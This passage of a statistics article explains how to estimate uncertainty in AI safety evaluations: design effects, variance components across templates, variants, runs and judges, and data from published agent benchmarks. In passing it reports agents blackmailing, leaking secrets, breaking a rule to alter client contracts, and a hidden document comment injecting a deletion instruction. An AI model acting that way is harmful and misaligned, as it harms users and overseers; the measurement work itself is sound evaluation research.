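Järviniemi and colleagues ran about 27,000 trials per model across their 11 environments. Even if ρ were only 0.01, these would be equivalent to about 1,060 independent trials for estimating a model's failure rate in new environments. This reduction doesn't apply to their comparisons between factors, because they varied the factors within every environment.

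### A simulation with 20 tasks

Milletarì and Kundu show the effect in simulated data, where the right answer is known. They gave each of 20 tasks a success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then simulated runs of each task at that probability. With 20 runs per task, the average success rate was 0.4825. They computed its standard error in two ways from the same 400 outcomes. Grouping the runs by task gave 0.073. Treating each run as a separate task gave 0.025, which is 2.93 times smaller. Squaring 2.93 gives a design effect of about 8.6, so the 400 runs estimated the average about as precisely as 47 independent runs would.

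They also repeated the calculation with between 2 and 100 runs per task. The pooled standard error kept shrinking as they added runs, while the other standard error levelled off. The pooled formula divides the variance of a single outcome by the number of runs, and that variance stays close to 0.25 here however many runs are added. At 100 runs per task, the pooled standard error would be about 0.011.

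The formula that respects the tasks has two parts. With *M* tasks, *N* runs on each, a variance τ² between the tasks' true success probabilities and an average run-to-run variance *q*, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{q}{NM}.$$

Only the second part gets smaller with more runs. In this simulation, it alone contributes a standard error of 0.020. Removing it completely would lower the total standard error only from 0.073 to 0.071, because the rest comes from having 20 tasks.

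Pooling would be correct only if the evaluator drew a new task for every run. Here, the pooled figure of 0.025 is far too small for conclusions about new tasks and somewhat too large for conclusions about these 20 tasks alone, where the correct figure is 0.020.

### Unequal templates and families of templates

The formula assumes the same number of trials on every template. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn that plugging in the average number understates the loss when sizes vary. They recommend a correction once the standard deviation of the sizes exceeds 23% of their mean. One version, with *m̄* for the mean size and *CV* for that ratio, is

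$$1+\bigl[(CV^2+1)\,\bar m-1\bigr]\rho.$$

Suppose the invented test had 50 trials on each of four templates and 450 on each of the other four. The total would still be 2,000 and the average 250, but *CV* would be 0.8 and the design effect about 93, so the trials would be equivalent to 21 independent ones instead of 35. The number falls because the overall failure rate gives each large template nine times the weight of each small one. Averaging the eight template failure rates equally brings the equivalent number back to about 34.

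Related templates are harder to handle. Milletarì and Kundu note that treating tasks as independent draws is a modelling assumption, and that related tasks may need a different model. Some of the environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built are related. Kaur notes that real benchmarks often consist of a modest number of templates and paraphrase families.

The derivation extends to this case. Let families contain *t* templates each, and let ρ′ be the correlation between trials from different templates in the same family. Each trial now has *m*(*t* − 1) further relatives, so the design effect becomes

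$$1+(m-1)\rho+m(t-1)\rho'.$$

If the eight invented templates were four pairs with ρ′ = 0.1, the design effect would rise from 57 to 82 and the effective sample size would drop to 24. If the two templates in a pair were as alike as two runs of one template, the test would in effect have four templates, and its 2,000 trials would be equivalent to fewer than 18 independent trials. The standard formula has no term for similarity between templates, so an evaluator who counts eight templates would not notice the difference.

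### Each model and behaviour has its own effective size

Effective sample size depends on the model and the behavior being measured, as well as on the templates. Suppose a second model also failed in 10% of trials on the invented test, but at nearly the same rate on every template. Its ρ would be close to 0, and its 2,000 trials would be worth close to 2,000 independent trials. A model's ρ for leaking secrets can also differ from its ρ for blackmail in the same scenarios. In health research, *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* lists a separate correlation for each of 39 patient characteristics, and warns that design effects don't carry over easily to other settings because they depend on the number of patients per cluster.

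Estimating a single ρ across several groups can also inflate it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same answers repeatedly. An accurate judge almost always accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, so pooling the two makes its judgments look highly correlated merely because it is accurate. Two reasoning models appeared to have much higher correlations than the rest, but the difference vanished when the calculation treated correct and incorrect answers separately. In a safety test, pooling a common behaviour with a rare one would inflate ρ in the same way if each behaviour had its own templates.

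The estimate of ρ is imprecise when there are few templates. Without template 8, the invented test's ρ would be 0.12 instead of 0.226, and the remaining 1,750 trials would appear to be worth 56 independent trials. The smaller test looks more informative only because it leaves out the worst scenario. "About 35" is therefore a rough figure, and an evaluator should give little weight to the difference between 35 and 45.

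*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes an AI agent keeps for itself, treats the design effect as only a rule of thumb for adjusting a variance. Its 360 runs covered 36 facts, ten runs each, with a correlation of 0.077 and a design effect of 1.69, which raised the runs needed per group for a planned comparison from 97 to 164. For the result itself, the study relied on a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole facts with all their runs and recomputes the result to show directly how it would vary from sample to sample.

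### Why the effective size does not belong in an exact binomial formula

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials with the same failure rate. Evaluators often use it to compute an "exact" confidence interval, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which suits small counts better than an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Binomial counts are whole numbers, but using the effective sample size as the number of trials can produce a fractional count. For the invented test, it would give 3.5 failures in 35 trials.

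Kaur advises against this. The formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and 35 was rounded after a division. Rounding the number of failures matters more than rounding the number of trials, because 3 in 35 is 8.6% and 4 in 35 is 11.4%.

A more serious problem is that the design effect matches only the variance, not the probabilities of particular outcomes. For example, the chance that the invented test finds no failures can vary widely even when the true rate is 10%, ρ is 0.226 and the effective size is 35 trials. The binomial formula with 35 trials gives 2.5%. If about a third of all possible templates have a failure rate of 30% and the rest never fail, the test finds no failures only when all eight of its templates are of the second kind, which happens about 4% of the time. If the template rates instead follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, with the same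 mean and spread, the chance is about four in a million.

Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one that models the dependence. One option is a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the template rates follow a beta distribution. Another is generalized estimating equations, which allow for correlation within templates without assuming a distribution for the template rates.

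The exact formula is fine when the units are independent. In Kaur's example, taken from the Claude 2 model card, the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. With prompts as the units, the interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. The interval therefore applies to the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, not the share of harmful responses.

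Survey statisticians use a modified form of the shortcut. Korn and Graubard proposed it in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998), arguing that ordinary binomial intervals don't apply to complex surveys. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, gives an adjustment that shrinks the effective size further to allow for a poorly estimated variance. With eight templates, it would cut the invented test's effective size from 35 to about 24. This method is also an approximation, and it can't be used when a test finds no failures, because the estimated variance is then zero and the effective size is undefined.

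In that case, the US National Center for Health Statistics uses the nominal sample size instead and has a reviewer look at the estimate, according to Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*. The agency also suppresses any percentage with an effective sample size below 30, though the invented result would narrowly pass that test. It suppresses a percentage, too, if its interval is more than 5 points wide and more than 1.3 times as wide as the percentage itself. For a rate of 10% the limit is 13 points, and a standard error of 5 points gives an interval about 20 points wide, so the agency would suppress the 10% under its default rules.

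## Splitting the variance by template, variant, run and judge

The intraclass correlation of 0.226 is calculated as if all 250 trials on a template were interchangeable. But runs of the same variant share names, details and wording, so failures may be concentrated in a few variants. A G study separates the variance due to templates, variants and repeat runs. The version here covers a single model. Testing several models adds terms for the differences between them, which are needed to calculate reliability coefficients.

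### The nested model

Variants are nested in templates, meaning each variant belongs to only one template. Montana State University's course notes *Nested Designs and Nested Factorial Designs* give an example of an engineer who overlooked nesting. The engineer measured strain in glass parts from five machines, each with four heads numbered 1 to 4, and analysed the data as if the same four heads had served every machine, when there were actually twenty heads. Similarly, variant 1 of one template and variant 1 of another are different variants that share only a number.

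In the invented test, each template has its own 25 variants. Järviniemi and colleagues instead switched the same twelve factors on and off in every environment, so their factors were crossed with environments, and each factor had an average effect across all of them.

The score of run *r* on variant *v* of template *t*, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, is then a sum of four parts:

$$Y_{tvr}=\mu+\tau_t+\nu_{v:t}+\varepsilon_{r:v:t}$$

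Here μ is the average failure rate over the universe of generalization. The template effect τ is the template's failure rate, averaged over all the variants it could have, minus μ. The variant effect ν is the variant's failure rate minus its template's, and the run effect ε is the run's score minus the variant's failure rate. For example, suppose μ is 10%, a template has a failure rate of 40%, and one of its variants has a failure rate of 55%. A failure on that variant is scored 1, which is the sum of the four terms: 1 = 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.45.

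The variance components σ²ₜ, σ²ᵥ and σ²ᵣ are the variances of these three effects. Brennan stresses that they describe single trials, because they are easily confused with the variance of an average.

### Estimating the components

Analysis of variance starts from mean squares, which measure the spread at each level of the design. Suppose there are *k* templates, *b* variants of each template and *c* runs of each variant. The degrees of freedom at a level are the number of deviations that can vary independently.

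| Source | Mean square | Degrees of freedom (invented test) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | $MS_t=\frac{bc}{k-1}\sum(\bar Y_t-\bar Y)^2$ | *k* − 1 = 7 | $\sigma^2_r+c\,\sigma^2_v+bc\,\sigma^2_t$ |
| Variants | $MS_v=\frac{c}{k(b-1)}\sum(\bar Y_{tv}-\bar Y_t)^2$ | *k*(*b* − 1) = 192 | $\sigma^2_r+c\,\sigma^2_v$ |
| Runs | $MS_r=\frac{1}{kb(c-1)}\sum(Y_{tvr}-\bar Y_{tv})^2$ | *kb*(*c* − 1) = 1,800 | $\sigma^2_r$ |

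The expected values show what inflates each mean square. Template averages differ partly because the templates differ, but also because each template happened to get certain variants and the runs on them happened to turn out a certain way. Setting the observed mean squares equal to their expected values and solving removes these extra contributions:

$$\hat\sigma^2_r=MS_r,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_v=\frac{MS_v-MS_r}{c},\qquad \hat\sigma^2_t=\frac{MS_t-MS_v}{bc}$$

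In the invented test, the eight failure rates have a variance of 0.0203, so MSₜ is 250 times that, or about 5.09. Suppose the failures are spread across the variants so that MSᵥ is 0.164 and MSᵣ is 0.063. The estimated variance components are then about 0.020 for templates, 0.010 for variants and 0.063 for runs. Rounding the run component to 0.060 makes the three add up to 0.09, the variance of a single trial.

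To get the variance of the overall failure rate, divide each component by the number of templates, variants or runs in the whole test:

$$\frac{0.020}{8}+\frac{0.010}{200}+\frac{0.060}{2000}=0.00258$$

| Source (invented test) | Component | Share of a single trial's variance | Contribution to the variance of the overall rate | Share of that variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.020 | 22% | 0.00250 | 97% |
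| Variants | 0.010 | 11% | 0.00005 | 2% |
| Runs | 0.060 | 67% | 0.00003 | 1% |
| Total | 0.090 | 100% | 0.00258 | 100% |

The standard error is √0.00258, or about 5.1 percentage points. Runs account for two thirds of the variance of a single trial but only 1% of the variance of the overall rate, because the test averages over 2,000 of them.

Published decompositions often give only each source's share of the variance in single-trial scores. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, ran 213 scenarios five times each on four systems. On measures scored by a judge model, repeat trials contributed 40% to 80% of the observed variance, more than any other source. Averaging over five trials divides the trial variance by five. If trials made up 60% of the single-trial variance and scenarios the other 40%, scenarios would supply 77% of the variance of a system's average score, and running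 more trials per scenario could remove at most the other 23%.

The components also explain the intraclass correlation. Two runs of the same variant have a correlation of (0.020 + 0.010)/0.090 ≈ 0.33, and two runs of different variants of a template have a correlation of 0.020/0.090 ≈ 0.22. Each trial shares its variant with 9 other trials and only its template with 240, so its average correlation with those 249 trials is 0.226.

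Splitting the variance shows where it comes from and helps predict the precision of other designs. The split isn't needed to calculate the current test's standard error, which follows from the spread of the eight template rates.

### Why each variant needs more than one run

Suppose the evaluators had run each of template 8's 25 variants once and seen ten failures. Every variant might have a 40% failure rate, or ten variants might always fail and the other 15 never fail, in which case some detail in those ten triggers the behaviour. Running each variant only once cannot distinguish these cases, however many variants there are.

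Running each variant twice can show whether failures depend on the variant or vary from run to run. Two runs of the same variant agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time if all variants are equally likely to fail, and every time if each variant either always fails or never does.

With one run per variant, the bottom row of the first table disappears, and MSᵥ estimates only the sum σ²ᵣ + σ²ᵥ, which is 0.070 in the invented test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the same problem for models answering benchmark questions. With one answer per question, the estimated chance of success is either 0 or 1, so a model's particular strength on a question cannot be distinguished from a lucky guess.

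Ten runs per variant still leave a lot of noise. If all 25 variants of template 8 had a true failure rate of 40%, their observed rates would have a standard deviation of √(0.24/10), or about 15 percentage points. So if one variant fails twice in ten runs and another fails six times, that is weak evidence that the details matter. Across the whole invented test, the variance of the observed variant rates within templates is about 0.016, and nearly 40% of that is noise from the runs. The formula for σ²ᵥ removes this noise by subtracting MSᵣ.

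### Judges as a crossed facet

So far, each run has had one score. If several judges each score the record of every run, judges are crossed with the other facets, and the model gains four terms: one for judges and one for the interaction of judges with each of the three levels. With *J* judges, the variance of the overall rate becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2_t}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_v}{kb}+\frac{\sigma^2_r}{kbc}+\frac{\sigma^2_j}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{tj}}{kJ}+\frac{\sigma^2_{vj}}{kbJ}+\frac{\sigma^2_{rj,e}}{kbcJ}$$

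The judge component σ²ⱼ measures how much judges differ in overall strictness. The template-by-judge component σ²ₜⱼ is large if judges disagree about particular templates, for instance if only some of them count a blackmail email that the model drafts but never sends. The variant-by-judge component covers disagreements over particular variants. The last component combines disagreements over single runs with each judge's inconsistency.

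Only adding judges can reduce the σ²ⱼ term. If the judges available for the invented test differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 3 points (σ²ⱼ = 0.0009), and we ignore the interactions, the standard error with one judge rises from 5.1 to 5.9 points. With 80 templates instead of eight, and still one judge, the choice of judge would account for 78% of the remaining variance.

A test with a single judge can't estimate the judge variance σ²ⱼ, and its estimate of the template variance also includes the template-by-judge variance σ²ₜⱼ. This is fine if the judge is a fixed facet, but otherwise the analysis understates the error.

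Judges can be the largest source of variance. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. Differences between repeats of the same judgment accounted for less than 0.5%. All the judge-related terms together came to 73%, and to between 68% and 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time. The responses came from only 36 prompts and were mostly harmless, so the variance was concentrated in a few borderline cases. Judges would probably disagree less on an agentic test with a clear criterion, such as whether the model sent the email.

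Separating a judge's inconsistency from real disagreement between judges requires repeat judgments, just as separating differences between variants from chance requires repeat runs. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a G study of automated essay marking, had 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so it had to treat the highest-order interaction as error. *EVA-Bench* had its judge score each trial three times, which measures that judge's consistency but not whether another judge would agree with it.

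### Probability and log-odds scales

With yes/no outcomes, the run component can be calculated from the variants' failure rates. A run of a variant with failure rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for a variant that fails 40% of the time, about 0.02 for one that fails 2% of the time, and zero for one that always or never fails. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the run component is the average of this variance over all variants.

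The components so far measure differences between failure rates, so they are on the probability scale. The alternative is to model the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], as the sum of a template effect and a variant effect. This logistic model has no separate run component because *p* determines the chance variation in a yes/no outcome. Its effects can take any value without pushing a predicted rate below 0% or above 100%.

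When failures are rare, the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in the failure rate. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a failure rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 1% only to 2.7%. In every row of the table below, half the templates in an imagined universe lie 1 unit of log-odds above a central rate and half lie 1 unit below it, so the spread in log-odds stays the same.

| Central rate | Rates of the two kinds of template | Average rate | Template variance, probability scale | Intraclass correlation |
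|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% and 73% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 3.9% and 23% | 13.6% | 0.0093 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.37% and 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.00013 | 0.009 |

In the bottom row, the failure rate is seven times as high on one kind of template as on the other, although the intraclass correlation of 0.009 makes templates look unimportant. With eight templates, 250 trials on each and no differences between variants, templates would still account for 69% of the variance of the overall rate.

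Messing fitted both kinds of model to results from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which the language models' average accuracy was about 84%. Differences between questions made up 72.2% of the variance of the average in the ordinary model and 71.4% in the logistic one. The terms for prompt wording made up 2.7% in the ordinary model and 6.1% in the logistic one. The choice of scale should matter more when outcomes are rarer.

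The probability scale suits the standard error of an overall failure rate because that rate is an average of probabilities. The log-odds scale is better for comparing how much templates differ in a test with rare failures and in one with common failures. Converting an average log-odds back into a percentage gives the central rate in the table, not the average rate, so the two kinds of result are not interchangeable. The log-odds of 0% is also minus infinity, so the logistic model's estimates for the three templates without failures in the invented test depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of template effects.

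### How poorly eight templates determine their own variance

The estimate of 0.020 for the template component rests on eight failure rates, or 7 degrees of freedom. If template rates are normally distributed, 7 times the estimated variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-square distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. That quantity falls between 1.69 and 16.0 in 95% of cases. The 95% interval for the true variance therefore runs from 7/16.0 ≈ 0.44 to 7/1.69 ≈ 4.1 times the estimate. (Strictly, this applies to the variance of the observed template rates, but variants and runs contribute only 3% of that here.)

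For the invented test, the interval for the template variance runs from about 0.009 to 0.083, or a standard deviation between templates of 9 to 29 points. The standard error of the overall rate could be from 3.3 to 10 points, and the effective sample size from about 8 to 80. Thirty templates would narrow the interval for the variance to between 0.63 and 1.8 times the estimate.

More runs would not help, because the degrees of freedom depend on the number of templates. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with 7,200 simulated ratings of language learners' writing. The ratings come from three models, four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The 95% interval for the variance between runs was 0.104 to 0.112. For the variance between models, it was 0.020 to 4.136, with the upper end about 200 times the lower, because there were only three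 models.

*Estimating variance components in Stata* (Marchenko, 2006) includes an engineering example with the same problem. Ten bars from each of three castings of an alloy gave an estimated variance between castings of 6.8, with an interval from 0.8 to 57. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how the software around a model affects its measured safety. It included only five models, so a reliability coefficient of 0.25 had an interval from 0 to 0.88, too wide to support a single composite safety index for deployment decisions.

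Even wide confidence intervals for a variance component may be too narrow. Jiang, Raymond and colleagues (2022), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Confidence Interval Methods for Generalizability Coefficient*, simulated exams with three or five raters. Their 95% intervals for the variance between raters contained the true value only about 82% of the time. Adding students and exam questions tended to make these intervals less accurate. Intervals based on Satterthwaite's approximation, which assigns an approximate number of degrees of freedom to a combination of mean squares, performed about as badly as those from simulation. Satterthwaite warned in 1946 that the approximation may be poor when the components have few degrees of freedom, according to *A Modified Satterthwaite (1941,1946) Effective Degrees of Freedom Approximation* (2024).

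The invented test's rates are also far from normally distributed, with three at zero and one at 40%. Template 8 alone accounts for 63% of the sum of squares between templates. The upper limit of 0.083 is suspiciously high, because the template variance cannot exceed 0.09 if the average failure rate is 10%. It reaches 0.09 only if every template always fails or never does, and five of the eight templates had rates in between.

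Skewed rates with a long tail make the variance harder to estimate. If the template rates follow a beta distribution with mean 10% and variance 0.020, the standard error of the variance estimated from eight templates is about 92% of the true value, against 53% for normally distributed rates. In a more extreme case, one template in 50 always produces a failure and the others never do. The true variance is still about 0.020, but a random sample of eight templates has an 85% chance of containing none of the bad ones, which makes the estimated variance zero.

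In *Improved large-sample confidence intervals for ratios of variance components in nonnormal distributions*, Burch proposes intervals that don't assume normality. But they require an estimate of kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, and eight failure rates give a very poor estimate.

The bootstrap can also estimate standard errors for the variance components. Li (2023), in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*, compared four methods on simulated scores of 100 people on 20 items. With highly skewed data, the normal-theory formula gave standard errors that were about a third too small. The bootstrap did better, but only with the right choice of what to resample. Resampling people while keeping the items fixed made the standard error of the item component 57% to 91% too small. An evaluator who resamples runs but keeps the same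 eight templates makes the same mistake. Even resampling templates can't reveal a kind of template that is missing from the eight. Li's simulations also had 20 items to resample, so the bootstrap may work less well with only eight templates.

### Negative estimates

The estimators above subtract one mean square from another, so they can give negative estimates even though a variance can't be negative. In the Montana notes, the mean square was 11.3 for machines and 18.9 for heads, with 16 measurements per machine. If the machines had been a random sample, their estimated variance component would have been (11.3 − 18.9)/16 ≈ −0.47.

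In a safety test, the estimated template component is negative when templates differ less than expected by chance. Suppose eight templates had 23, 23, 25, 25, 25, 25, 27 and 27 failures in 250 trials each, and MSᵥ were 0.09. MSₜ would then be about 0.009, and the estimated template component would be −0.0003.

If the true template variance is zero, a design like the invented test gives a negative estimate about 57% of the time. But a negative estimate does not show that all templates have the same true rate. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points around an average of 10%, and variants made no difference, the estimate would still be negative in about 15% of tests.

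The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, as NCME's slides and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* do. This is harmless for a minor component but risky for templates. Setting the template component to zero, based on only eight templates, brings back a standard error that treats all trials as nearly independent. Reporting the upper end of the interval alongside the zero is safer.

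A significance test of whether a variance component is zero also needs adjusting, because zero is the lowest value a variance can take. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the usual reference distribution for a likelihood-ratio test is wrong in this case. For a single component, the standard p-value is twice as large as it should be, so the test misses real differences between templates too often.

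### Choosing an estimation method

Analysis of variance uses only the mean squares and assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. It works best when every template has the same number of variants and every variant has the same number of runs. When the numbers are unequal, there are several ways to calculate the mean squares, and they give different estimates.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead looks for the components that make the data most probable under a normal model, after allowing for the fact that the overall average is also an estimate. It cannot give negative components, and it handles unequal numbers easily. On a balanced design it agrees with analysis of variance as long as no estimate is negative. Kishore got the same values from both to three decimals, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. In the R package lme4,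 which Kishore and Messing both used, the model for the invented test is one line:

```
lmer(failure ~ 1 + (1 | template) + (1 | template:variant), data = trials)
```

The residual variance in the output is the run component. Ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't account for the average being estimated, which matters when there are few templates. For the invented test, it would give a template component of 0.017 instead of 0.020.

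Bayesian estimation starts with a prior distribution for each variance component and uses the data to update it to a distribution of plausible values. These values are never negative, and an evaluator can carry the uncertainty about the template variance through to the failure rate. Kishore suggests it as one option when a facet has few levels. But eight templates provide little information about the template variance, so the prior strongly affects the estimate, and an evaluator should report the results under more than one prior.

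For a balanced test with a moderate failure rate, such as the invented one, REML or analysis of variance is adequate for the estimate itself. A Bayesian logistic model is more attractive when failures are rare or many templates have none. But a Bayesian model doesn't solve the problem of skewed rates if it assumes the wrong distribution. In Li's simulations, one that assumed normal scores gave standard errors about a third too small on the most skewed data, as did the normal-theory formula.

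## How much failure rates differ between scenarios in published tests

The correlation between trials was 0.226 in the invented test. In published tests of AI agents, this correlation ranges from nearly 0 to almost 0.8, depending on the model and on what the researchers score.

In most of these tests, the researchers write one version of each scenario and run it several times, so the correlation between its runs reflects names and wording as well as the basic situation. The comparable figure in the invented test is therefore 0.33, the correlation between two runs of the same variant.

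### Unsafe actions by office agents

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle email, calendars, documents, files and chat messages in simulated versions of Google's and Slack's services. Of its 44 tasks, 24 test safety. In one, an agent must clean up a chat channel without removing colleagues who are only on leave. A program scores each run by comparing the databases before and after it, so scoring needs no judge model. Irreversible harm, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider, gives a negative score and counts as an unsafe action.

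In a pilot, the team ran one agent 30 times on each of 40 tasks and found an intraclass correlation of 0.48. The 1,200 runs therefore give only as much information as about 80 independent runs, and more runs on the same 40 tasks could not raise that number above 83.

The 40 tasks include ordinary office work, so 0.48 doesn't describe unsafe actions in particular. The pilot's split-half reliabilities allow a closer estimate. Li and colleagues divided each task's runs at random into two halves, calculated a rate for each half, and correlated the two sets of rates across tasks. The Spearman–Brown formula then converts the result into the reliability of all *m* runs together:

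$$R_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the design effect for *m* runs per task. For unsafe actions, the reliability was 0.843 with 10 runs and 0.943 with 30, and both values imply a ρ of about 0.35. For success on the ordinary tasks, ρ is about 0.58.

A reliability of 0.943 means that another 30 runs would put these tasks in nearly the same order, not that other tasks would produce a similar overall rate. The differences between tasks were stable when the team repeated the pilot's setup with five runs per task. The tasks' average scores correlated at 0.918 with the pilot's.

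The main experiment allows a rough estimate of the correlation, ρ, for each model. The team ran each safety task five times, for 120 trials per condition, and calculated intervals by resampling whole tasks. Dividing an interval's width by 3.92 gives the standard error, which can be used to calculate the effective sample size and ρ. The table covers the six models on OpenClaw, a program that carries out the model's tool calls. Each model had instructions for using the services and a list of general rules, including five about safety.

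| Model | Unsafe-action rate | 95% interval | Equivalent independent trials | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 8–40% | 27 | 0.9 |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 10–38% | 35 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 11–35% | 47 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 3–27% | 30 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3–19% | 54 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 0–15% | 45 | 0.4 |

The published intervals are in whole percentages, so the last two columns are approximate. Still, the first three models have the same failure rate but quite different effective sample sizes. Opus's 120 trials give little more information than one trial per task would, because on each task it misbehaved in nearly all trials or nearly none.

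Two of the tasks show this. In one, a legal document forbids changing client contracts until the clients have been told. Opus changed all five contracts in 5 of 10 runs on OpenClaw. Five of the 10 runs were in a condition without the added instructions, where Opus never took an unsafe action on any task, so it must have broken the rule in all five runs of the condition in the table. In the other task, a comment hidden in a document tells the agent to delete a section, and Opus never obeyed it. An evaluator testing the condition in the table would have reported a failure rate of 100% with only the first scenario and 0% with only the second.

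Failure rates also differ widely between scenarios in other safety tests. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B's failure rates on the blackmail, leaking and server-room scenarios have a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

Agents took unsafe actions about 10 percentage points more often on tasks that involved several services than on tasks with one, and the rate was higher for tasks with several services in 30 of 33 experimental conditions. Li and colleagues caution that these tasks may simply be more complex. They also designed the 24 safety tasks to elicit violations, so both the rates and the spread between tasks may differ in everyday office work.

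### Agents that answer questions or phone calls

There is more data on how well agents do their jobs than on how often they do harm. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most models 64 times on each question from GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools such as web search, and FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. Some of the models had no search tool. *EVA-Bench*, the test of voice assistants, also reports how much of the variance comes from its scenarios. The table shows the ranges across models, with the pilot for comparison.

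| Source | What the researchers scored | Scenarios' share of single-trial variance |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, pilot | Unsafe actions | about 0.35 |
| Li and colleagues, pilot | Success on ordinary tasks | about 0.58 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Correct answers, GAIA | 0.30–0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Correct answers, FRAMES | 0.50–0.74 |
| *EVA-Bench* | Task completion | 0.33–0.47 |
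| *EVA-Bench* | Faithfulness to instructions and policies | 0.21–0.42 |
| *EVA-Bench* | Speaking at the right moment | 0.07–0.22 |

The lowest correlation on GAIA was GPT-4o's on the hardest questions, of which it answered only 6.6% correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the same questions correctly and had a correlation of 0.63. Rare outcomes lower the correlation on the probability scale, so a low correlation in a safety test with few failures doesn't show that the scenarios are alike.

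Mustahsan and colleagues call a correlation below 0.5 poor and one above 0.75 good because they want to know whether an agent behaves consistently when given the same question again. For generalizing to new questions, a high correlation is a disadvantage, since each extra run on the same question adds less information. GPT-5's 1,664 runs on its 26 hardest questions still gave a 95% interval of 28% to 60%. Treating the runs as independent would have given 44% ± 2.4 points.

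Their estimates also fall as the number of runs grows. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the correlation was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. The authors describe this as regression to the mean. A simpler explanation is that their formula for the variance between questions uses the spread of the observed averages without subtracting the part due to variation between runs, which is large with only two runs per question.

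In *EVA-Bench*, runs contributed more variance than scenarios even on the measures that needed no judge, where runs accounted for 53% to 100% of it. One probable reason is that a simulated caller talks to the assistant aloud, and a misheard confirmation code early in a call can change everything after it. Of the three measures in the table, scenarios mattered least for timing, probably because timing depends more on the assistant's speed than on the reason for the call. On the measures that needed a judge, the judge model's inconsistency contributed between 5.5% and 37.5% of the variance.

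These shares understate the differences between scenarios because they leave out differences in average score between fields. The 213 scenarios come from three fields (airline customer service, human resources and IT support), and the analysis treated field as a fixed effect. A company that wanted to use a voice assistant in a fourth field would have to allow for such differences.

### How large run-to-run noise is

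In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems scored by automated tests. They tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two programs for running them and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Each configuration attempted all 500 problems ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

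Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the noise. Tiny differences in hardware arithmetic can still change a word. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions.

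All ten attempts used the same 500 problems, so these ranges don't include variation from the choice of problems. Other results in the study show how large that variation is. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every problem, it would have solved about 0.5% of them in all five of five attempts and 88% in at least one. It actually solved 15.5% in all five and 52.9% in at least one. So the agent could solve some problems reliably and had little or no chance on many others.

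DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over the ten runs. If each run used 500 new problems, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs on one set of problems would reduce this only to about 1.6 points, because the choice of problems contributes roughly 1.5 points by itself.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per problem, which is sensible for developers who want to know whether a change to their agent improved its score on this benchmark. More runs would help little in a safety test with a few templates and thousands of trials, because run noise is already small there.

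### Different questions, different rates

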